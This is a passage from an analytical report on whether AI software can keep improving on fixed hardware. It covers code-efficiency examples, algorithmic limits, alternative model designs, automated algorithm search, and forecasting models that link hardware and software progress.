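*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, proposes a different cause. Progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's speedup may likewise simply be the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI.

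This is a serious alternative, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Both accounts may be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and AI assistance contributing more later. But METR saw Anthropic's training compute for each stage, which should have helped it tell the two causes apart, and it still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas if AI assistance is the main cause, progress should speed up further as the assistants improve.

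### Progress while compute was still growing

This evidence doesn't show what would happen if hardware progress stopped. METR found that Anthropic's training compute was not growing faster than before, but it was still growing. OpenAI's may have grown unusually fast in 2026. Even if AI assistance explains the whole acceleration, it helped researchers who had more chips for training and experiments each year. For software to progress independently of hardware, the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software would have to work without those extra chips.

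Laboratories could get closer to such a test without stopping anything. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how, using made-up numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP, then uses newer methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its best 2026 model. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports that software became about 3.3 times more efficient. But some of that gain may depend on the larger training run.

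To remove this effect, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress, counted in doublings, and would lower an estimate of r by the same share. Davidson guesses that the true correction is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. Comparing the Transformer with an LSTM after years of compute growth would require a larger correction.

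Davidson asks AI companies to publish such figures. Researchers could use them, along with each model's training compute and a version trained on the old data, to estimate how much of OpenAI's break came from compute, data and algorithms. But people and AI systems would still have found the methods behind those figures with a growing supply of chips for experiments. To remove the effect of that growth, a laboratory would have to give one research group a fixed set of chips for a year or more and compare its progress with that of groups whose supply kept growing.

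## How much room is left, and which software designs are little explored

Software can keep improving on fixed chips only if much better programs for those chips are possible, whether people or AI systems do the research. Much better everyday software is clearly possible, because most of it runs far slower than the hardware allows. For AI, much depends on designs that few people have tried at scale, and on whether those designs suit existing chips.

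### Waste in existing code

In *A Plea for Lean Software*, the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) complained that programs had grown enormously while doing much the same work as before. Around 1970 a text editor could run in 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 editors needed about 100 times as much, though they still just inserted, deleted and moved text. Wirth quoted a rule he credited to a colleague, Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." People now call it Wirth's law.

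Wirth blamed bulky software on vendors who added almost every feature customers asked for, and on deadlines that left no time to simplify a design. To show that programs could be smaller, he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote a complete system, Oberon, from scratch within three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes.

Wirth offered the law partly as a joke and admitted that nobody could prove or refute it. Some of the bulk also provides things people want. Chen's MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2025) calls performance the currency of computing because programmers can trade it for security, portability or code that is easier to maintain. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2020), Charles Leiserson, also of MIT, argues that chips improved so quickly for decades that programmers could prioritize making code easy to write over making it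 fast.

### From six hours to 0.4 seconds

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article by Leiserson and colleagues, made matrix multiplication a famous example of such waste. The operation combines two square grids of numbers into a third. Chen works through a version with 4,096-by-4,096 grids, which takes about 137 billion operations. The test server has 18 processor cores and can do at most 836 billion operations a second. In principle it could finish in 0.16 seconds, but a simple Python program takes nearly six hours.

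| Version | Seconds | Gain over the version before | Total gain | Share of the server's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Divide and conquer | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 13% |
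| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 42% |

Python is slow because another program, the interpreter, has to read and carry out each statement every time it comes up, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program before it runs. Java combines the two approaches.

The order of the loops matters because memory delivers numbers in blocks of neighbours. A program that works along a row uses every number in a block, while one that works down a column uses only one before fetching another block. The worst loop order took 17 times as long as the best. When the lecturers split the wrong loop across all the cores, the job took 532 seconds, about ten times as long as on a single core.

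Divide and conquer repeatedly splits the grids into quarters until the pieces fit into the small, fast memory next to each core. Vector instructions let a core do several multiplications at once. The compiler can insert them automatically, but a programmer who chose them by hand used them better.

These implementation improvements made the job 53,292 times faster without reducing the number of multiplications and additions. That speedup is equivalent to 31 years of Moore's law. It can't be repeated, because the last version already runs at 42% of the server's peak speed, so further work of this kind could make it at most 2.4 times faster.

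The speedup also looks larger because it is measured against Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is completely unsuited to this job and gives "very exaggerated results". Few programmers would write these loops themselves, because they can call Intel's ready-made library, which took 0.41 seconds in Chen's test. Schardl's *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) found that the library needs only 0.30 seconds after a slow first run. The tuning therefore gained nothing over what was already available. Chen calls matrix multiplication an exception and warns that other programs have less room for improvement. AI models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, and their developers have used tuned libraries for years.

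Some of the remaining room comes from new hardware. Schardl tested the divide-and-conquer version on a newer server with 48 cores and 5.5 times the old machine's peak speed. It took 1.09 seconds, hardly less than the 1.3 seconds on the old machine. After Schardl rewrote its innermost part by hand for the new chip, it took 0.052 seconds, a 21-fold gain. Each new generation of chips creates new inefficiencies for programmers to remove, and these would stop appearing if chips stopped changing.

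Developers rarely remove the waste in most software because doing so takes skilled work. Leiserson said in the Communications of the ACM article *Moore’s Law* that the industry should "get real about investing in performance engineering". AI systems that write code make this work much cheaper, so a one-off gain across ordinary software looks likely whether or not hardware progress halts.

### Where proofs set a limit

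For some problems, mathematicians have proved the least work any method must do. A million names can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million). In the worst case, comparing two names rules out no more than half of the orders still possible, so a method that sorts by comparing names needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons, or about 18.5 million. Merge sort, from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so eighty years of further research could have reduced that number by less than 3%. Limits like this are one reason almost half of the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied hardly improved.

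A proof of this kind covers only the methods it describes. A program can sort whole numbers without comparing any two of them, by dropping them into bins according to their last digit, then the next one, and so on. Proofs also tend to set a minimum for only one kind of step. On a quantum computer, searching an unordered list of N items takes about √N looks at the list, and no quantum method needs substantially fewer. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), the agents made one implementation of this search 2.57 times faster. They presumably did so by reducing the work involved in each look, since they could not substantially reduce the number of looks.

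More often the best known method is far from the best proven limit. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) must take at least n² steps, since the program has to read all the numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps, and the best theoretical method takes about n^2.37. Small improvements still turn up. For 4 × 4 matrices, the school method needs 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 needs 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported a method that needs 48 when the numbers are complex, found by a system of the same name that uses language models to search for algorithms. Applied repeatedly to 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the new method would need about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

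For many planning problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, most researchers believe that no method is fast in every case. Sometimes it is provably hard to guarantee even a good approximation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work in which researchers used AlphaEvolve, which can also find better algorithms, to strengthen two such hardness results, one of them for round trips. These limits apply to the worst cases, but the solvers in the earlier sections gained most of their speed on typical ones.

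Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation it takes to learn a language or to do research. The irreducible loss L₀ limits how well a model can predict text, but not how little computation it needs to reach a given loss above that limit. For AI, people have to estimate the remaining room for software progress in other ways.

### What human learning suggests

The usual argument that AI software has a lot of room to improve is that people learn from far less text. By about the age of 13, a child has heard or read about 100 million words. Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. Since the brain can learn from so little text, today's training methods must be far from the best possible.

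The gap in computation is much smaller, though. Davidson and Houlden put the brain at about 10^24 operations over 30 years, and the largest Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 to train, roughly 40 times as many. On these figures, a child's brain does over a thousand times more computation for each word than the model did in training, although much of it goes into seeing and moving. With hardware fixed, a method that learned from less text by computing more on each word would help where good text had run out, but it wouldn't reduce the computation needed for training.

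The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because they have to learn about thousands of subjects and dozens of languages, which no child does. People also learn by seeing, acting and asking questions. These ways of learning probably explain only part of the difference, because blind children also learn to speak well.

The main objection is that children start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which should count as part of the brain's training. If so, it would be fairer to compare childhood to fine-tuning, which also needs little data.

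This objection is only partly convincing. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 800 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times more. Evolution therefore can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, but it could have passed on a good starting structure and a good way of learning. Both count as software in this report's sense, and in principle researchers could find something similar. The objection does undermine any forecast of when they would. The brain's way of learning evolved through trial and error across an enormous number of animals, and nobody knows how many experiments a more direct search would take. It may also depend on the brain's hardware, which stores and processes information in the same place, unlike a modern AI chip.

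### Designs that few people have tried at scale

Most of today's language models are transformers that learn by backpropagation and then stop learning. Researchers have proposed alternatives to nearly every part of such a system and have developed some of them much further than others.

The best developed idea is to use only a small part of a network at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Leading developers have adopted this design, so part of its gain is already in today's models. But the chips' memory still has to hold all the parameters, and when many tokens are sent to the same experts at once, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, includes a search for better ways to place the experts. Choosing individual neurons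 instead of large blocks would avoid much more arithmetic, but hardly anyone has done this in a large model. AI chips are fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and picking out scattered ones can take longer than computing them all.

A second possibility is for a model to keep learning while people use it. Today a model can take notes, but its parameters don't change after training ends. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) tests a method that continues training a model while it works on a single hard problem, such as writing faster code for a graphics processor. The model makes 512 attempts, learns from the results, and repeats this 50 times. The researchers compare it with the same model making 25,600 attempts without learning, which properly separates the effect of learning from the effect of making many attempts. Learning from thousands of different jobs without overwriting older knowledge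 is harder. Learning during use can also require more hardware. If each customer's copy of a model learned different things, a company could no longer serve them all with one set of parameters, and sharing parameters is a large part of why these models are affordable.

Training without backpropagation is a more radical change. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, and the chip has to keep every layer's results in memory until the calculation returns to that layer. An alternative is to change all the parameters slightly at random, run the network forwards, and see whether the result improves. In 2023 Malladi and colleagues used a version of this, called MeZO, to fine-tune a model with 30 billion parameters on a single chip, which had enough memory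 for only 2.7 billion with backpropagation. But each trial gives very little information about billions of parameters, so such methods need many more steps. They have worked best on models already pretrained with backpropagation, and no developer has published a leading language model pretrained without it.

A model could also look facts up instead of storing them in its parameters. In 2021 DeepMind's RETRO searched a database of two trillion tokens for passages similar to the text it was working on, and predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. Part of that gain probably came from finding near-copies of the test text in the database. DeepSeek's Engram (2026) looks up short sequences of words in a large table inside the model, and did better than a mixture of experts with the same number of parameters and operations. A table like this can be kept in cheap, ordinary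 memory, which makes the idea attractive if AI chips are scarce. Nobody has worked out how much of a model's ability consists of facts it could look up, and how much it has to learn.

Learned models can use exact programs for some of their work. A model with 37 billion active parameters performs about 74 billion operations for every token it writes. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, so a calculator program needs a tiny fraction of the computation and makes no mistakes. Exact programs can also check a model's output, as in Google DeepMind's quantum work. Present-day computers can't run the larger quantum circuits to test them, so the agents had to prove each new circuit correct with the proof checker Lean.

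凤凰网 reports a 290-fold speed-up for a quantum routine that computes the arcsine function, and an 11.8-fold reduction in the resources needed for a calculation about nuclear fusion. Both figures are estimates for a future quantum computer, so nobody has timed them. Human researchers also had to choose the directions and state exactly what each circuit should do. Nobody can write such an exact specification for most tasks that people give to AI, such as writing a good report.

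The design closest to everyday use is code that a machine writes for one particular chip, as Schardl did by hand. In the system *KernelFoundry* (2026) describes, a language model writes many versions of a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code. The system compiles each version for the chip, checks its output against a trusted version's, and times it. It keeps the fastest example of each strategy, not just the fastest overall, because a slower approach may lead to a better one later. This could bring expert tuning to many programs that never got any. However, it can't take a program past the chip's peak speed, and code that passes the tests may still fail on unusual inputs.

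### The hardware lottery

Several of these designs look promising on paper but run badly on present chips. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Researchers knew the main neural network methods by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks became popular only around 2012, running on graphics processors developed for video games. Hooker's example of a design held back by hardware is the capsule network, which is meant to recognise objects from different angles but relies on operations that are slow on the chips that suit ordinary networks.

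Schardl found a very small example of this. One version of the innermost part of the matrix program loaded numbers from the fastest memory half as often as another and used slightly fewer instructions, so it should have been faster, but it took 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. It relied on instructions that rearrange numbers, which only one part of each core could carry out. On Intel's next generation of chips, a second part can do some of this work, and Schardl thinks this version might be the faster one there.

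If chips stopped changing, software designs that run poorly on today's chips would never get hardware that suits them better. The transformer would keep the advantage over the LSTM that it gets from processing many words at once, and selecting individual neurons might never become worthwhile. Software therefore has less room to improve on fixed chips than it has overall. This limit is serious because the comparison with the brain suggests that some of the largest gains may need different hardware.

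How strict the limit is depends on which kind of hardware progress stops. If factories could no longer make smaller or cheaper transistors, engineers could still arrange the same transistors into chips specialised for particular tasks. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who won the Turing Award for their work on chip design, have argued that there is a lot to gain from such chips. Leiserson is more cautious in Communications of the ACM, because a special-purpose circuit has to be in use most of the time to justify the space it takes up. If software could run only on existing chip designs, new specialised chips would not be an option.

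Some neglected software designs might benefit if chips stopped improving. At present, a team that spends two years making an unusual design run well has to compete with rivals whose standard designs have moved to faster machines in the meantime. If the machines stayed the same, the team's work would keep its value, and more people would have a reason to try unusual designs because there would be little else to improve.

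### Automated search for algorithms

AlphaEvolve offers some of the best measurements of how much room for improvement is left in heavily used software. A user gives it a problem, a simple first program and a way to score programs automatically. Google's Gemini language models then generate changes. AlphaEvolve runs, scores and stores each new program, and uses the better ones as starting points for further changes. The table gives results from the 2025 announcement and from Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

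| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| Assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing power recovered |
| Matrix-multiplication code for Gemini | 23% faster |
| FlashAttention code | up to 32.5% faster |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing to storage |
| A large model at the payments company Klarna | training twice as fast |
| Models of molecular forces at the software company Schrödinger | about 4 times faster |

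The gains are smallest where experts had already worked hardest. Google's own engineers had every reason to tune code that runs on a huge number of machines, and there AlphaEvolve found improvements ranging from 0.7% to about a third. The two outside companies gained much more, probably because nobody had tuned their programs as thoroughly. (AlphaEvolve has also improved circuits in Google's AI chips, but that is hardware progress.)

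A large speedup in one piece of code may speed up the whole program only slightly. The 23% improvement in the matrix code shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which implies that this code took up about a twentieth of the training time and that eliminating it entirely would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 improvements of 1% each. AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the models it runs on, creating a feedback loop, but these gains alone are far too small to keep the loop accelerating.

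They did save a lot of labour. Google DeepMind says that tuning such code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. In the follow-up, it reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that used to take people months. Setup time varies more. The developers tried AlphaEvolve on some 50 open problems in mathematics and needed only hours to set up most of them. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. By contrast, the specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, spent many months finding out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

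Newer systems work without Google's models or data centres. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system of about 400 lines of Python that used Claude Fable 5.1 to suggest better ways to fit circles into a given space. In one night on a home computer, it broke ten records in the public collection Packomania, for $27.72 in model fees. At that price, a chip shortage would not stop people from searching for algorithms whose results a computer can check within seconds. It could still hold back the search for better ways to train large models, where a single check can take weeks on thousands of chips.

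A search can raise its score without finding a better algorithm. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches by four systems of this type. The most common change was to adjust a number in the existing program. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to help. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so much of the computation repeated earlier work.

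Some of the gains also disappeared in new tests. Two of the four systems did worse on hidden test cases for at least 30% of the programming contest problems, even though their scores on the visible cases had risen. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden cases, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Pelleriti and colleagues used weaker models than those available at the end of 2026, and better models may waste less effort. But adjusting numbers, like removing waste from code, brings real gains that eventually run out.

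Researchers can guard against such illusions by measuring carefully. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of search to the old problem of fitting a formula to scattered data. The search used up to 60 processor cores, but the researchers reserved the whole machine for the final timings so that other jobs could not distort them. They also checked how well the new programs work on unfamiliar data, and compared the search with simply tuning the settings of existing methods.

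However, a search that selects programs by their speed on present chips will discard a design that would be faster on other hardware, just as the version with fewer memory loads lost in Schardl's test. Automated search can therefore quickly exhaust the improvements possible on existing chips, but it won't find designs that run slowly on those chips unless someone scores programs another way, such as by counting operations.

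## Why forecasts should model hardware and software separately, and how to link them

METR measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. If that trend continues, the time horizon will reach one month in 2029. But compute also grew exponentially over those years, and according to a 2025 news report, OpenAI's spending plans implied slower compute growth from about 2028. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put those plans into their model and project the one-month milestone for 2033 instead. At an 80% success rate, they project it seven years later than if the trend continued.

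A forecast that only extends a past trend line combines hardware and software progress, which depend on different things. The supply of chips depends on factories, electricity and budgets, which people can count and to some extent plan years ahead, but extending the line doesn't take those plans into account. Software progress depends on research, whose results nobody can schedule. A new data centre costs billions of dollars and adds capacity for its owner, while a better training method can run on every suitable chip in the world at almost no further cost. Hardware and software also have separate limits, since a shortage of electricity can stop a company from adding chips without making its programs any harder to improve.

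Governments have different ways to influence hardware and software. They can restrict chips through export controls or cap the size of training runs, but neither would stop a new method from spreading through a research paper. To estimate what a limit on chips would achieve, a forecaster needs separate figures for hardware and software, and an account of how hardware affects software.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

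Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 forecast, the "biological anchors" report, treated software separately from hardware. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford that much. Better software reduces the compute needed, so the forecast included an explicit rate of software progress. Its median date for AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people, was around 2050.

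That date now looks late. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that it may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Cotra had deliberately lowered the rate, partly because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. Epoch AI thinks Cotra's latest estimate is probably somewhere in the 2030s.

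Such a mistake matters more when hardware progress is slower. Suppose a capability needs a million times more effective compute than today's models have, and a forecaster assumes that software improves 1.4-fold a year when the true rate is threefold. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the mistake lengthens the forecast from 9 years to 19. If compute grows fourfold a year, the mistake lengthens it from 5.6 years to 8.

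Cotra's approach made the mistake easy to find and correct. Critics could replace the estimated rate of software progress and keep the rest of the calculation, which they could not have done if the report had extended a single trend.

### How fast software has been improving

Replacing the rate requires a better estimate, and the published estimates differ a lot. The table includes Scher's (2025) estimate from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and the judgement Anson Ho of Epoch AI reached after reviewing the others.

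| Source | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) | Pretraining |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95% interval) | Time horizon |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across three model families) | Benchmark scores |
| Scher (2025) | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (80% range around a personal estimate of 20) | Catching up with earlier models |
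| Epoch AI (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% range) | All training, including post-training |

Other estimates are close to the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models.

The table's rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Scher estimated the rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The estimated reductions ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold.

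Small samples easily produce such extremes. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth as much compute to train. If software kept improving fivefold every month, it would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Scher's results depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He argued that their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models would look very efficient by comparison. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that his objection was wrong. His other doubts are harder to dismiss. Developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra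 compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

Even a correct rate of catching up would not predict how far the best models would get after a hardware stop, because it includes distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from. The rate is more useful for judging a cap on training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 months.

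### Why past data barely separate the two

Compute and software improved together for most of the period covered by these estimates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, while software made training about 22,000 times more efficient. They could directly observe only the combined result, so they estimated each one's contribution statistically.

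Suppose developers use ten times more compute each year, and their models' scores rise by 10 points a year. To work out how much of that gain came from software, we would need to know how many points the extra compute would have brought by itself.

| Points from ten times more compute | Points left for software | Implied software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8-fold a year |
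| 5 | 5 | 10-fold a year |
| 2 | 8 | 10,000-fold a year |

All four rows fit the scores perfectly. In the last row, compute has so little effect that matching one year's software gain would take 10,000 times more of it. To choose between the rows, researchers need models that differ in compute but not in software.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra compute raises a model's score. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same methods and data. The first two families imply software progress of fivefold and fourfold a year. Scores rose much less with compute in the third, Llama 3.1, which implies 20-fold progress a year. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is different and had no good reason to leave it out, so their sixfold estimate uses the average effect of compute across all three families.

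It is just as hard to tell from past data whether software gains grow with scale. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their statistical model by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. Versions that allowed the benefit of scale to change, for example over time, did almost as well as their preferred version, which kept it constant. These versions would give very different forecasts if compute stopped growing. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the answer also depends on whether old or new methods serve as the baseline.

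#### Whitfill's criticism

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that software improves at a steady rate and is equally good at every laboratory in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can make the result too high or too low, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their software is.

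Suppose the laboratories with the best software also train on the most text, perhaps because good engineers improve both. Their models do well for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole advantage to the extra text, so it overestimates the effect of more text and underestimates software progress. The opposite happens if a laboratory with better software can lead the market with a modest amount of text and sees no reason to pay for more. Its competitors use more text and do no better, so text looks less useful than it is, and the formula attributes too much of the general improvement to software.

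Whitfill finds a hint that the second bias is the larger one. In experiments that keep the software fixed, the removable loss falls with the amount of text, D, roughly as D^(−0.37). Ho and colleagues estimate an exponent of only about 0.04. They calculate the rate of software progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Dividing the logarithm of threefold yearly growth by nine would reduce the estimate to about 1.13-fold a year.

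Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it shouldn't replace the original estimate. The experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. A proper correction would also change both the yearly improvement and the number it is divided by. In Whitfill's simulations of the bias, when true progress was 45% a year, a moderate link between good software and large datasets made it look like 16.5%, and an equally strong link in the opposite direction made it look like 93%. These figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much software quality varies between laboratories.

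More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or methods at random. Failing that, researchers could look for events that change a laboratory's compute without changing its software. A late delivery of chips might be one, if the laboratory didn't use the delay to improve its methods.

### A worked hardware stop

Suppose training compute has been growing 4.1-fold a year and software improving threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 12.3-fold a year. This is plausible, since Davidson and Houlden use about tenfold and Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses about 15-fold. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow a thousandfold in two cases, one where both trends continue and one where training compute stops growing.

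| | Compute, yearly growth | Software, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4.1-fold | 3-fold | 12.3-fold | about 2.7 |
| Compute stops, software is independent | none | 3-fold | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Compute stops, and 88% of software's doublings stop too | none | 1.14-fold | 1.14-fold | 52 |

The years in the last column are the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For the last row, threefold growth is 1.58 doublings a year. If 88% of those doublings disappear, 0.19 a year remain, which is 1.14-fold growth.

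Before the stop, all three rows look the same. A forecaster who knows only the 12.3-fold total can't tell whether a thousandfold gain would take six years or 52. The forecaster needs to know both growth rates and how they are connected.

The 52 years are an illustration, not a forecast. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, 88% of past doublings came from the two scale-dependent improvements. That share depends on using the LSTM as the baseline and on experiments that didn't cover data or post-training, so it may not apply to the future. The last row also removes everything those two improvements contributed, although another invention like the Transformer could bring a large gain even on fixed hardware.

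The remaining 12% could also be too high, because researchers found those improvements while their experiment compute was growing. The rates measured for small models at fixed training compute, 1.3- to 1.7-fold a year, may be too high for the same reason but are probably a better guide. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take 13 to 26 years.

### A simple link for slowdowns

Hardware progress may well slow down without stopping. A small formula can cover both cases:

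a = a₀ + s × c

Here a is the number of times software efficiency doubles in a year, and c is the number of times training compute doubles. a₀ is the part of software progress that would continue if compute stayed fixed, and s is the number of extra software doublings that come with each doubling of compute.

In the example above, a is 1.58 and c is 2.04. If software is independent of hardware, s is 0 and a₀ is 1.58. If 88% of software progress comes from scale, a₀ is 0.19 and s is about 0.68. If compute growth then halves to 1.02 doublings a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 3.8 years with independent software. In the 88% case, software slows to 0.89 doublings a year and the same gain takes 5.2 years.

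The difference is less than a year and a half, compared with 46 years when compute stops growing. A forecaster who expects only a slowdown can therefore be fairly wrong about the link between hardware and software without missing the date by much, but if growth stops, the link matters more than almost anything else.

The formula is an approximation. Each method has its own s, so a new invention can change the value. Researchers could estimate s by training new and old methods at several levels of compute. The formula also leaves out compute for experiments and AI researchers, which existing forecasting models treat in more detail.

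### How existing models link hardware and software

#### Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, experiment compute links hardware progress to software progress. The time horizon depends on software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so if all compute grows half as fast, the time horizon eventually grows half as fast too. If the number of human researchers keeps growing at its previous pace, the slowdown is about 45% instead of 50%.

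The model also requires a steady relationship between effective compute and the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that it roughly held over a 10,000-fold range of compute. They estimate that the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.45. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would lengthen the time horizon about 23-fold, for example from one hour to about three working days.

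Extra compute seemed to help less at the top of the range. When the forecast allowed for this, a slowdown in compute delayed the one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. But two model families are not much evidence, and the forecast assumes that AI researchers could not keep software improving without more compute.

#### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model allows for that. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how it works. Like Cotra, Davidson starts from the compute needed to train AGI, but he divides research on both software and hardware into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of them. How much research gets done depends on the share of tasks AI has taken over and on the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. That research improves software, which raises effective compute and allows AI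 to take over more tasks.

In this loop, a hardware stop keeps training runs from growing, leaves no additional compute for experiments or AI workers, and ends the benefit from research on better chips. Software can still improve the AI workers, so progress does not have to fade as it does in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model.

With Davidson's original settings, his model put AGI in 2040. Compute and software both progressed faster than those settings assumed, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. As with Cotra's forecast, each input could be updated without changing the model's structure. *GATE*, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

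#### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models a similar loop but divides research skill into coding and "research taste". Coding lets a company run experiments faster. Taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, so a company with better taste makes more progress per experiment. In the model, thinking can only partly replace experiment compute, and once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less. But taste can keep improving because it rises with effective compute.

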